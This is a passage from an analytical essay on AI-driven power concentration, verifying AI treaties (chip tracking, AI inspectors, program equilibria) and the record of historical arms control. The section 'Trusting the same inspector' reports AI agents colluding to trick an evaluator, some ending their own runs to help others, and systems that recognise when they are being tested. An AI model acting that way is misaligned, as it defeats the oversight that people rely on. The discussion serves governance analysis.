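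Realists, who think states mainly seek security, have reason to expect a world system because nuclear weapons let even a small state destroy a large one. Constructivists, who think ideas and identities shape what states want, can draw on Wendt's argument for one. Liberals expect trade, institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war is practically impossible. Jebari and Adler note that trade rose from about 25% of world output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022. They suggest that if a world system forms at all, it will probably take centuries rather than millennia.

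Not all realists agree. John Mearsheimer argues that states will not submit to institutions that serve as tools of their rivals, and that the "stopping power of water" prevents any state from conquering distant regions. Jebari and Adler reply that drones, satellites and cyberattacks have made oceans less of a barrier than they were for the British Empire.

Their conclusion supports the singleton hypothesis less than it may appear to, because their definition covers both Wendt's world state and a voluntary union of sovereign states. Their main realist example is Deudney, whose nuclear union is an alternative to a world state. Even if all three schools are right about the future, several independent powers could still exist.

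### The first AGI project

These gradual processes would hardly affect a reflection that lasted five years, but a lead in AI might produce a singleton much sooner. In a note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it.

The argument begins with a decision that every such project must make about whose instructions the AGI will follow. The obvious answer is that the project's own board has the final say. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control a system that might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and sabotage rival projects. Whether to share that power would be the board's choice.

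The chance that a single agency will form whatever anyone prefers depends on how fast AI improves, how long it keeps improving, and whether the project developing it needs anything from outsiders during that time. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become that agency, because its government can watch it and take it over. Other countries could restrain a national project by threatening war, or by withholding chipmaking equipment, until it gave them access to the AI.

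A project run by several countries would be harder to threaten, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential enemies outside. The coalition that MacAskill and Hadshar propose would therefore make a world government more likely to emerge.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also become dominant through growth alone. The researcher Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. After AGI, however, a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce still more output, so growth itself might keep speeding up. Davidson represents this with the equation

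Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy grows faster. Suppose k is 0.001, bloc A starts with 60 units of output and bloc B starts with 40. Their initial growth rates are then 6% and 4% a year.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
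| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation breaks down soon afterwards, when A's output becomes infinite, but it illustrates how a modest lead can become overwhelming.

If countries trade freely, they grow together as one bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with others, the rest of the world could outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies already have that much. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70% on its own.

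Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries can copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology developed elsewhere. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to foreign factories, where most of the world's workers and machines are, so many of the new robots would be built abroad. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

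Hanson expressed a related doubt in his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought a single AI project might improve itself fast enough to take over the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations, most of them made outside any one project, so a team that traded and copied innovations would usually do better than one that kept everything to itself.

A commenter on the version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* posted to the LessWrong forum replies that copying would slow sharply once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and be able to leak them. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. Those exceptions matter because rivals would have good reason to do both.

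*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, RAND, 2026) simulates 20 years of competition between a leading bloc and a follower. The leader has a head start of between three months and two years. The follower catches up in about a fifth of the simulations. The leader ends up with at least 100 times the follower's income in 39–62% of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusts. An intelligence explosion occurs in 96% of those cases.

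These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Sytsma uses one number to set whether a lead in technology reinforces itself, and draws it evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5. Any value above zero counts as an intelligence explosion, so about five-eighths of the simulations include one from the start. Roughly 78% of these reach the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The model is therefore more informative about what would follow an intelligence explosion than about how likely one country is to dominate. It also leaves out alliances, and a country with 1% of its rival's income might still have nuclear weapons.

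### The race for sunlight

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson points out that a country could make a temporary economic lead permanent by taking the rest while it was ahead.

A post on the EA Forum describes how a race for that energy might go. An actor mines asteroids and turns the material into solar collectors orbiting the sun, which then power more mining. Growth is slow at first and extremely fast at the end. In an earlier 31-year plan that the post draws on, 99% of the mining happens in the last four years.

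The post estimates that after four years of this feedback the first mover would have about 80 times its original collecting area. To catch up, a rival starting then would have to invest about 80 times what the first mover originally did, or $40 billion if the first mover had spent $500 million. A great power could afford that, but it might not be able to build and launch so much equipment in time. The first mover could also put its collectors closer to the sun and shade everyone else's.

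The estimate implies that collecting area doubles about every seven and a half months. A rival with better machines could therefore catch up without spending more. If it began four years late with the same investment, but its collectors doubled every four months, it would catch up about four and a half years after starting. A head start would be decisive only if the leader also kept its technology to itself or stopped the rival by force.

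In one of several objections, a commenter asked what justified the estimate that a complete set of collectors would take 20 to 60 years to build, and the author conceded that the range was a subjective judgement. The commenter thought construction could be much faster, since a colony that doubled in size every month could take Mercury apart in about four years. But machines that could do this in space could presumably do it on Earth too, so every power that had them would start expanding at once, and none would give a rival a year's lead.

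Faster growth would widen gaps sooner, to 80-fold in little more than six months with monthly doubling, but rivals would know that and watch each other closely. The post gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could disguise the project as ordinary asteroid mining, even briefly. Another commenter doubted even this, because most of the necessary technology does not exist and developing it quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo.

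### How far apart the leaders are in 2026

The leading American AI companies' best models score close to one another. In early December 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 65 on one widely used index, and the best models from OpenAI and Google each scored 62, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") by the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026). The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

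Other measures suggest a much smaller gap between the two countries than the scores of 65 and 47, which are about 28% apart relative to the higher score. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October.

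Much of the difference comes from the tests. In late October, the index added harder reasoning and more realistic software and research tasks. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the previous version. 祁 thinks the new tests may reveal differences that the old ones missed. The gap may also be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

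If AI made progress ten times faster, a nine-month lead, which would be modest in most industries, could give the leader time to make seven and a half years of progress at today's pace. Whether the lead then grew or shrank would depend on how soon the follower's progress also sped up.

Based on these scores, one American company seems unlikely to get far ahead of all the others soon, although the scores do not cover unreleased models. A government that merged the three leading companies would have a larger lead. China's AI ability is spread more widely. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. This makes a single dominant Chinese project less likely, but a treaty would have to restrain more developers.

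### If a singleton is coming

Suppose a singleton has a 0.3% chance of forming each year. The chance that one would form is then 1.5% over five years and 59% over 300 years, and over 10,000 years it would be practically certain. Treaties among independent powers could therefore easily cover a five-year period of reflection, but powers that wanted a very long wait would need to plan for a singleton.

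The powers could influence what kind of singleton forms. A treaty might set up joint bodies that gradually gained authority, until no member could leave and the union itself became the singleton. Restraint could continue through that change, but it would probably not survive if one power won outright and wanted to settle the galaxies at once.

Rivals who wanted to prevent such a victory would have to act early. In Sytsma's simulations, once the leader has five times the follower's income, the follower's side responds with measures such as tight controls on chips. At their strongest, these measures prevent a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion but in only about 12% of cases with one.

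Believing the hypothesis could also make restraint harder. A power convinced that a single agency will end up in charge has more reason to race, or to start a preventive war while it can still win.

### If several powers remain

If no singleton ever forms, independent powers would have to keep up the restraint for the whole wait. How hard that would be depends on what kept a singleton from forming.

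Balancing coalitions would be the most helpful reason for a single agency not to form, as far as restraint is concerned. Powers that can unite to stop one of them from dominating the world can probably also unite to stop it from launching a probe. They would already be in the habit of watching one another and have the means to respond.

If technology spread too quickly for anyone to stay ahead, no power could safely ignore the others, but many more actors would eventually be able to launch. Bostrom also mentions cryptography, which could make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control. Cryptography could also hide a launch project from a treaty's inspectors.

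Distance would be the worst reason for a singleton not to form. If independent colonies around other stars were the obstacle, they could send out their own probes, and the powers on Earth would already have lost the ability to make everyone wait.

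## Can AI systems verify and bind agreements between powers?

As long as everyone who could launch a probe is on Earth, the powers can watch one another, and AI might make this easier. AI systems could detect violations, make promises more credible, or enforce the rules themselves. Enforcement would require the most trust, because a power can check an AI inspector's findings but may be unable to resist an AI enforcer.

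Most proposals concern treaties that limit AI development. Those limits matter for a long reflection because a state that secretly built superintelligence might be able to end the reflection for everyone.

### Counting chips and checking their work

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, which they think is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting known sites, counting the chips and installing cameras. Future chips could help prove their location by answering signals from trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the United States could first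 develop such checks for its export controls, which would test them for use in wider agreements.

It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could re-run a random sample in a facility that both sides trust. If 1% of the records were false and re-running a job always exposed a false record, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The operator would also have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a violation.

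The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

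An H100 working at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them would take about five years to reach the limit. A data centre with 100,000 would take about seven hours. That is less than 0.1% of a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of the data centre's chip-hours each year.

Limiting the connections between chips would make this less demanding. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of 128 H100s and slowing the links between the groups. Training a large model requires the groups to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering written questions requires very little. Their example uses Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

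| Activity | Data each group must send or receive per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Training with methods designed for slow links | About 13 megabytes |
| Answering written questions | Up to 85 kilobytes |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes |

The limit on data transfer would make even the more efficient kind of training about a hundred times slower. Inspectors could check the equipment without seeing any code. But loading the model at the permitted speed would take 75 days, so operators would need supervised periods of faster transfer. Scher and Thiergart stress that the numbers are illustrative and that better training methods would require tighter limits.

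They expect most of the methods they describe to need years of development, but think physical access can often substitute for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, likewise rates physical inspection as ready to use. However, it cites a judgement that the most demanding level of auditing, designed to detect active deception, is not yet feasible.

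Counting chips cannot show how dangerous a model is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only one of them, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement exists for the harm an AI system might do.

The draft treaty would also restrict research, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so interviews and whistleblower protections could help reveal banned work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions.

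### An inspector that keeps secrets

A government might refuse inspections because the inspectors could learn its military plans or copy its AI models. An AI inspector could examine the secrets and report only whether the government had kept the rules.

Scher and Thiergart describe a version of this, an "evaluations bot" that rival countries would build together. The countries would first agree on the bot's code and instructions. They would then compare digital fingerprints, short strings of characters that change if anyone alters the files, to confirm that the agreed version was running. Inside a sealed facility, the bot would read the host's code and records, run its own tests, and give an answer. The operators would then erase its memory.

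If each inspection could only return yes or no, it would reveal at most one bit of information. A year of monthly inspections would reveal at most 12 bits, while a large model can occupy about eight trillion bits. A written explanation could reveal much more, so the powers would have to decide in advance what would follow a "no", which might be a visit by human inspectors.

Cryptography can do something similar without AI. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes using these proofs to show that a country's warhead records comply with a treaty while keeping the details classified. False proofs are extremely hard to produce, but the method works only for rules that people can state exactly, and it can't show that the original records were true. An AI inspector could judge vaguer questions,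 such as whether a research project would help to build a forbidden launcher, but the powers would have to trust its judgement, which no proof could guarantee.

They would also have to trust the chips it ran on. According to the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*, the United States and Russia held decades of arms-control talks without agreeing on a chip design that both could trust, though each trusted its own. Two powers might therefore run the same inspector on two sets of chips, one from each country, and release an answer only if the results matched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record a data centre's network traffic for later checks.

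### Why the time to respond shrinks

Inspectors have to find a violation while the other side can still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused AI development, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed, it would need 12 months to catch up. At first, 81% of its progress would come from copying the leader, and that progress would slow as less remained to copy.

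Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but both keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The later a secret project starts, therefore, the less time it needs to catch up.

Let w be the time available to respond, in months, and m the rate at which monitoring finds a violation. The chance of finding it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 points if both comply, and a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If the other side catches it and resumes development, it gets 1, the same as in an open race. Cheating doesn't pay if

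2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1 + e^(−mw) × 3.2, which simplifies to m ≥ 0.383/w

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m points. Neither country will accept a loss of more than 1.5 points, which is the difference between its payoffs from cooperating and racing. Both conditions can hold only while w is at least 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Time to respond (months) | Cost of enough monitoring (points) | Worth paying? |
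|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. If both countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, but doubling the cost prevents any agreement. Countries that are nearly equal have less time to respond. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

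Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, even though the original leader might still win the later race. The response time shrinks because computing power grows, so this result depends less on those choices. It suggests that a treaty for a long pause should also limit how many new chips countries install.

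A very dangerous race can make the leader's threat to respond to cheating less credible. In one version of the model, racing from the start brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, so a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

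Humanity-wide restraint may also require more than deterring governments that weigh gains against losses. At the start of Gan's pause, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would catch only 32% of violations in time. Reducing a cheat's chance of success to 5% would take about 6.7 points from each country, more than four times what it gains from cooperating. If AI reduced the burden of monitoring by a factor of ten, the countries could sustain this stricter standard until about month 26.

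### Promises written in code

In the repeated game, powers keep their promises because they expect to meet again. Computer programs can sometimes cooperate without that expectation. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines two players who each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma. The programs can read each other's text before they choose. Suppose both players submit this one:

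*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

With the payoffs that Axelrod used, both players get 3. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Nobody can get the 5 points for cheating a cooperator, because changing one program also changes how the other behaves. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair forms what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. He proves that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the minimum the others could force on it. The folk theorem covers nearly the same outcomes, but only for patient players in repeated games.

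Cooperation between programs is fragile if it depends on their source code being identical. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy would make the other defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) instead uses programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, a theorem in logic implies that two such programs can find the proofs they need.

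*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If that probability is 5%, two such programs always cooperate, after an average of about 20 runs. A program that always defects against one of them averages only 1.2 points.

Tennenholtz's players give their programs to a shared computer, so both know which code will run, but governments have no such assurance. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the possible outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. In the paper's simulations, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about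 each other.

Fingerprints could help prove which AI model a government is using, but people still can't read a model's intentions from its code. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can say with certainty why an AI system made a particular choice.

A government's declared AI could also keep the treaty while a hidden project, using an undeclared system, prepared a launch. As in the repeated game, even a modest chance of launching a probe successfully could make the attempt worthwhile. Readable code can remove the need for patience, but the powers still need inspectors who can find hidden projects.

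A more practical idea from Scher and Thiergart is for countries to train their AI systems to refuse to help break treaties. If AI did most research and engineering, a government whose systems all refused would find it hard to build a secret launcher. They thought such training was probably feasible for the AI systems of 2024 after a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for far more capable ones. Rivals would also need to confirm that each country used the agreed training and had no other capable systems.

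### A jointly built enforcer

The powers could go further and jointly build an AI system to enforce the treaty, perhaps through an international AGI project like the one Forethought proposes. The system might control the interceptors that destroy forbidden probes, or hold a digital key that every launcher needs. If no party could override it, a declining power would not have to trust a rising rival's promises. This would solve the commitment problem for as long as the system remained stronger than everyone else.

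An enforcer that did so would be a singleton by Bostrom's broad definition, because it could defeat any threat to its supremacy and would decide who could take territory in space. Its purpose would still be much narrower than a world government's. The table also includes a version that the parties could switch off together, which would make the parties, acting jointly, the highest authority.

| | Enforcer nobody can override | Enforcer all parties can end together | World government |
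|---|---|---|---|
| What it decides | Whether someone is taking a forbidden step | Whether someone is taking a forbidden step | Potentially anything, including taxes and borders |
| Who can change its rules | Nobody | All parties by agreement | Its legislature or ruler |
| Who can end it | Nobody, unless its instructions include an ending | All parties by agreement | Its own institutions, if its leaders comply |
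| Main danger | An error in the rules becomes permanent | One party refuses to end the wait | It extends its powers or becomes a tyranny |

An AI enforcer with a narrow purpose could still need broad powers. To stop every forbidden launch, it might have to inspect factories, read private research and prevent anyone from building a stronger AI. It would also have to decide how an old rule applied to new inventions. If it could reinterpret the rule freely, its scope might grow like a government's, but if it couldn't, somebody might eventually invent a probe that the rule didn't cover.

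Timing is another problem. To resist the great powers, the enforcer would probably have to be more capable than any AI system they could build, and the draft treaty is meant to stop people from building such systems until they know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after researchers have spent years solving problems in AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the intended goals. The powers would therefore have to rely on inspectors and deterrence at first, and could build the enforcer only later.

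The draft treaty keeps people in charge in the meantime. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern it, and coalition members could impose sanctions for violations and, if necessary, disrupt dangerous projects. The two governments could end this arrangement much more easily than they could end one run by an enforcer nobody could override, but either of them could also break it more easily.

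### Trusting the same inspector

Leading AI models were not reliable enough in 2026 for rivals to stake their security on one. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports from that year of AI agents working together to trick an evaluator, with some ending their own runs to obtain information for others. This is troubling because an AI inspector would often have to examine other AI systems. The openness that lets AI systems make credible promises to one another could also help an inspector and the system it inspects collude against the people relying on them. The powers might therefore want each inspector to learn as much as possible about the systems it examines, while those systems learn very little about the inspector.

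Testing an AI inspector beforehand would provide only limited reassurance. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests can deter bad behaviour only if a system can't tell them from real use, and they link this to growing concern that AI systems recognise when they are being evaluated. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that countries should not rely on existing tests to show whether an AI system follows agreed rules, partly because its developers might interfere with the results.

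Rivals could adjust the penalties to allow for an inspector's random mistakes, as in the repeated game with false alarms. A hidden bias would be much worse. If each side thought there was a 10% chance that the other had secretly influenced the inspector, both might reject it even if neither had done so.

Each power could instead use its own inspector. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* reports that the parties inspected each other directly in 58 of the 61 bilateral verification arrangements it examined. The draft treaty follows this practice by supporting separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance. Each power could train an AI inspector to examine the same sealed records, and either AI could call for a visit by human inspectors. This would reduce the risk of a shared bias, but each host would have to be sure that its rival's inspector could not send secrets home.

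Uppsala University (2026) recommends continuous monitoring of computing power as the main method, with on-site inspections as a backup. AI could help by searching power records, chip inventories and network traffic for anything unusual, and people could check its findings before anyone imposed a penalty. A false alarm would then usually lead only to an unnecessary visit. A missed violation could be irreversible, so inspectors would also need to visit a random selection of the sites the AI had cleared.

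## How restraint among rival powers has fared in practice

Since 1946, rival powers have used inspectors, threats and shared rules to restrain one another. None of their agreements forbade anything as permanent as sending a probe to another galaxy. The agreements differ widely in what they banned and how easily members could cheat. The table compares seven of them and an informal agreement among scientists. Its ratings of temptation are rough judgements.

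| Agreement | What it forbade | Temptation | How others could see a breach | Who could respond | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Dangerous nuclear work outside a UN authority | Very high | International inspectors | The UN, without vetoes | Never adopted |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military activity and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | Low | Visits to any station at any time | Other members | Still in force |
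| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Nuclear weapons in orbit; national claims beyond the Earth | Low so far | Tracking, but no inspection of satellites | Other space powers | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | New nuclear states | High for a few | International inspectors and spies | The Security Council and great powers | One member left and tested a bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Making or storing biological weapons | Moderate | No inspectors | The Security Council, with vetoes | The Soviet Union broke it in secret |
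| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that destroy ozone | Low once substitutes existed | Air samples | Members, through trade restrictions | Almost complete phase-out |
| New START (2010) | More than 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Moderate | Satellites and inspections | The other side, by building more | Expired in February 2026 |
| Scientists' agreement on embryo editing (2015) | Births from edited embryos | High for a few people | Hardly at all before a birth | National courts | One scientist broke it in 2018 |

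The agreements that lasted mostly banned something that few members wanted, that others could detect, or that others could retaliate against in kind. Even the oldest has been in force for only 65 years, and none was tested by a chance to gain a permanent advantage by cheating.

### Who disarms first?

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that a UN authority should own or manage all nuclear activity that might endanger world security. The authority would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted everyone to ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls later, and it refused to give up its veto. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan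 went no further.

Each side's proposal would have left the other exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its bomb project while the United States kept its monopoly until it was satisfied with the controls. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed with nothing to stop the Soviet Union from continuing its project in secret. Neither could credibly promise the other what it would do in the later steps, which is the commitment problem Fearon described.

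This failure counts against a single authority as much as against treaties, because the plan would have created a world agency with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The conditions were also unusually favourable. Only one country had nuclear weapons, and it was offering to give up the small number it had, about nine.

### Bans on things few states wanted

The Antarctic Treaty succeeded partly because it required little of its members. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and some claims overlapped, so the treaty froze them all without ruling on their validity. No army badly needed a base there. Members may inspect one another's stations at any time, and nobody has found a serious military violation. In 1991 the members added a ban on mining, which has held while minerals have remained cheaper to mine elsewhere. From 2048, any member with voting rights can request a review of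 the ban.

The Outer Space Treaty is the closest existing law to a rule about settling other galaxies. It bars states from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or any other body in space, and requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do there. But it doesn't forbid launching a probe, and a member can leave with a year's notice. The ban on claims has lasted nearly 60 years, but nobody could have made much use of a claim in that time.

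Where states did see some advantage, they looked for gaps in the treaty. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing one. The United States decided that this did not break the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which Russia denied. The treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit.

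### A breach that others caught and one they missed

Members of the Montreal Protocol had a strong reason to comply, because they restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer members to switch to other chemicals. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, in the atmosphere was falling too slowly. Somebody had been releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year since around 2012. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of it to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions had dropped sharply by 2019.

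It took about six years to notice the breach and another year to correct most of it. That was soon enough to protect the ozone layer, though its recovery will be slightly delayed. But a secret launch project that went unnoticed for six years might already have sent its probe.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the real cause, but they had no right to visit the site and could not prove it. The programme's scale became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's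 president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

The United States had ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, so the Soviet Union was not retaliating for a known violation, though some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too. The size of the Soviet programme suggests that relying on whistleblowers is risky. Governments later spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets and still fail to catch cheats. An AI inspector that reported only whether it had found a violation might protect those secrets, but it would not resolve the concern that cheats would go undetected.

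### How far nuclear weapons spread

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. In 1975 there were six or seven, and today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit, but nobody knows how much. Many countries that could have built a bomb had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and others decided that it would cost too much or make them less safe.

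The treaty has also had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member, and inspectors discovered its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

This record is good enough to slow the spread of a weapon, but not for a ban that has to cover everyone. Four countries built their first bomb after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. If defections from a ban on probes came at random at the same rate, four in 56 years, there would be a 70% chance of none in five years but only a 12% chance of none in 30. That rate may be too high, since no new country has tested a bomb since 2006. It may also be too low, because the four countries had to live with their neighbours afterwards, and a defector who fled might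 not.

### The end of limits on American and Russian arsenals

The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their long-range nuclear weapons in 1972. Each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and later treaties added inspections, up to 18 a year under New START. Each could answer a violation by building more weapons, and a few hundred extra warheads would not have let either escape retaliation. The world's total has fallen from about 70,000 warheads to roughly 12,000. These treaties came close to the mutual restraint that Deudney favours, with no authority above the two powers.

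Several arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow later broke down. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, after 30 years. In 2019 it left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after 31 years, having accused Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

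New START expired in February 2026. That month, Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported handshake deal in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*. The United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed what might come next. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, and his government called for a new agreement that included China. By December, no negotiations had begun with Russia or China.

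The leaders of all three met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a "dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, points out that the three countries have held a similar dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results. It wants all five to freeze the size of their arsenals while they negotiate.

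New START expired without the two governments agreeing on a replacement. A treaty with no end date would have avoided this, but the two older treaties had none and the United States still left them. Since then, Russia and the United States have not rebuilt anything like their Cold War arsenals, and neither has used a nuclear weapon. But even a few months without an agreement might be too long for a ban that a single launch could break.

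### Scientists who agreed to wait

Biologists have twice tried something like a long reflection on a small scale. In July 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and a researcher who went ahead would have had trouble publishing the results. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules, and most of the work resumed after a pause of about seven months.

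Editing human embryos has been harder to control. An edit made at this stage can pass to all of a person's descendants. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create children this way until it was safe and society broadly agreed. No treaty backed this statement, though many countries had their own laws. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans and had not reported them publicly.

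A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work a specific crime. His breach did not start a race. It horrified most researchers and gave him no lead that others had to match. If he had launched a probe instead, imprisoning him would not have brought it back. Interest in the forbidden work has continued, and in 2025 American start-ups were raising money to research embryo editing.

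### Where AI agreements stand in December 2026

Governments and companies reached two agreements on AI safety in the autumn of 2026, neither of them legally binding, and the UN Secretary-General called for a third.

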